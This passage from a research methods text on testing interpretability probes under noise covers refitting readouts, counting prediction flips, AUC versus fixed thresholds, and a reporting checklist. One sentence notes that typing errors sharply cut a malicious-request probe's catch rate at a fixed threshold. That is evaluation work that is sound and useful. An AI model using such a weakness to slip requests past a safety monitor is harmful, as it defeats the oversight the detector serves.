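A probe refitted on ARC-Challenge gained 0.105. The activations therefore contained usable information that the frozen probe missed, so most of its failure there came from the readout. Refitting the probe on inputs with deleted words would show whether most of its failure on those inputs also comes from the readout.

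A failed refit is weaker evidence, because a readout can receive all the information it needs and still not learn to use it. Cha and colleagues showed this with fields that store handwritten digits. Their classifier reached 38.7% accuracy when given the hidden activations, outgoing weights and output bias, which together determine the field's output exactly. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they first computed the output from those same numbers and gave that to the classifier.

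### Counting changes in both directions

Average accuracy does not show changes that cancel out. Cha and colleagues trained one weight reader on randomly reordered and rescaled digit fields to make it more robust. Its accuracy on 200 test fields still fell from 66.0% to 55.5% under new transformations, a net loss of 21 correct answers.

| Change in the prediction | Number of fields |
| --- | --- |
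| Correct to wrong | 38 |
| Wrong to correct | 17 |
| One wrong answer to another | 21 |
| Any change | 76 |

The transformations changed 38% of the predictions, but the accuracy figures show a difference of only 10.5 percentage points.

The cancellation can be almost complete. HiddenProbe, another reader in the same study, is closer to an activation readout because it uses the responses of a field's hidden units. These fields apply a sine function to each hidden value, so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the field's output unchanged. Making such reversals in 10,000 test fields changed 10.5% of HiddenProbe's predictions but raised its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

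Khatri's probes show the same pattern for ordinary rounding differences. After the model had written 20 tokens, 6,671 verdicts flipped from the first class to the second and 6,813 flipped the other way. The number of inputs in each class changed by only 142, about 1% of all flips.

### AUC, thresholds and labels

AUC measures whether the readout still ranks inputs correctly, while a fixed threshold shows whether a deployed detector would make the same decisions. Label agreement shows whether a researcher would still give the unit the same name. The table applies all three to a neuron that responds to two images of buses and two of beds. The detector's threshold is 6, and the label comes from the image with the strongest response.

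| Effect of noise | Bus responses | Bed responses | AUC for "bus" | Detected as buses | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8, 7 | 5, 4.5 | 1 | both buses | bus |
| Every response falls by 3 | 5, 4 | 2, 1.5 | 1 | nothing | bus |
| One bed response rises to 7.5 | 8, 7 | 7.5, 4.5 | 0.75 | both buses, one bed | bus |
| One bed response rises to 9 | 8, 7 | 9, 4.5 | 0.5 | both buses, one bed | bed |

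In the second row, the detector stops working although the AUC and label are unchanged. The detector makes the same decisions in the last two rows, but the label changes only in the last.

A score measured at a fixed threshold can also improve greatly when the ranking hasn't changed. In *Unsure but Certain*, LLaDA's confidence exceeded 0.95 on 99.2% of its wrong answers under noise. Recalibration lowered this share to 0.4%, but the AUC stayed at 0.575, so confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

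The opposite can happen when only a few inputs' scores change. Typing errors barely lowered the malicious-request probe's AUC but greatly reduced the share of malicious requests it caught at a 1% false positive rate. Reports should state whether the threshold was kept from clean data or chosen again on corrupted data, because only keeping the threshold shows how a detector already in use would perform.

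### Reporting checklist

- **Readout:** the layer and token position, all preprocessing, and every offset and threshold, with a note of which stayed frozen.
- **Scaling:** the range of α and how it compares with real norms, with separate results for global and per-input scaling.
- **Place of the change:** stored activations, the running network or the network's weights.
- **Corruption:** the type, severities and affected part of the input, with the result for each random draw.
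- **Meaning:** how the researcher checked that the property survived, and the results on inputs that passed.
- **Reference points:** the change from a clean rerun and the difference between unrelated inputs.
- **Results:** clean accuracy, AUC, error rates at the original threshold, and label agreement where the readout names units.
- **Flips:** the number in each direction, including changes from one wrong answer to another.
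- **Diagnosis:** the model's behaviour, a second readout for the same property, and the original readout refitted on corrupted data.
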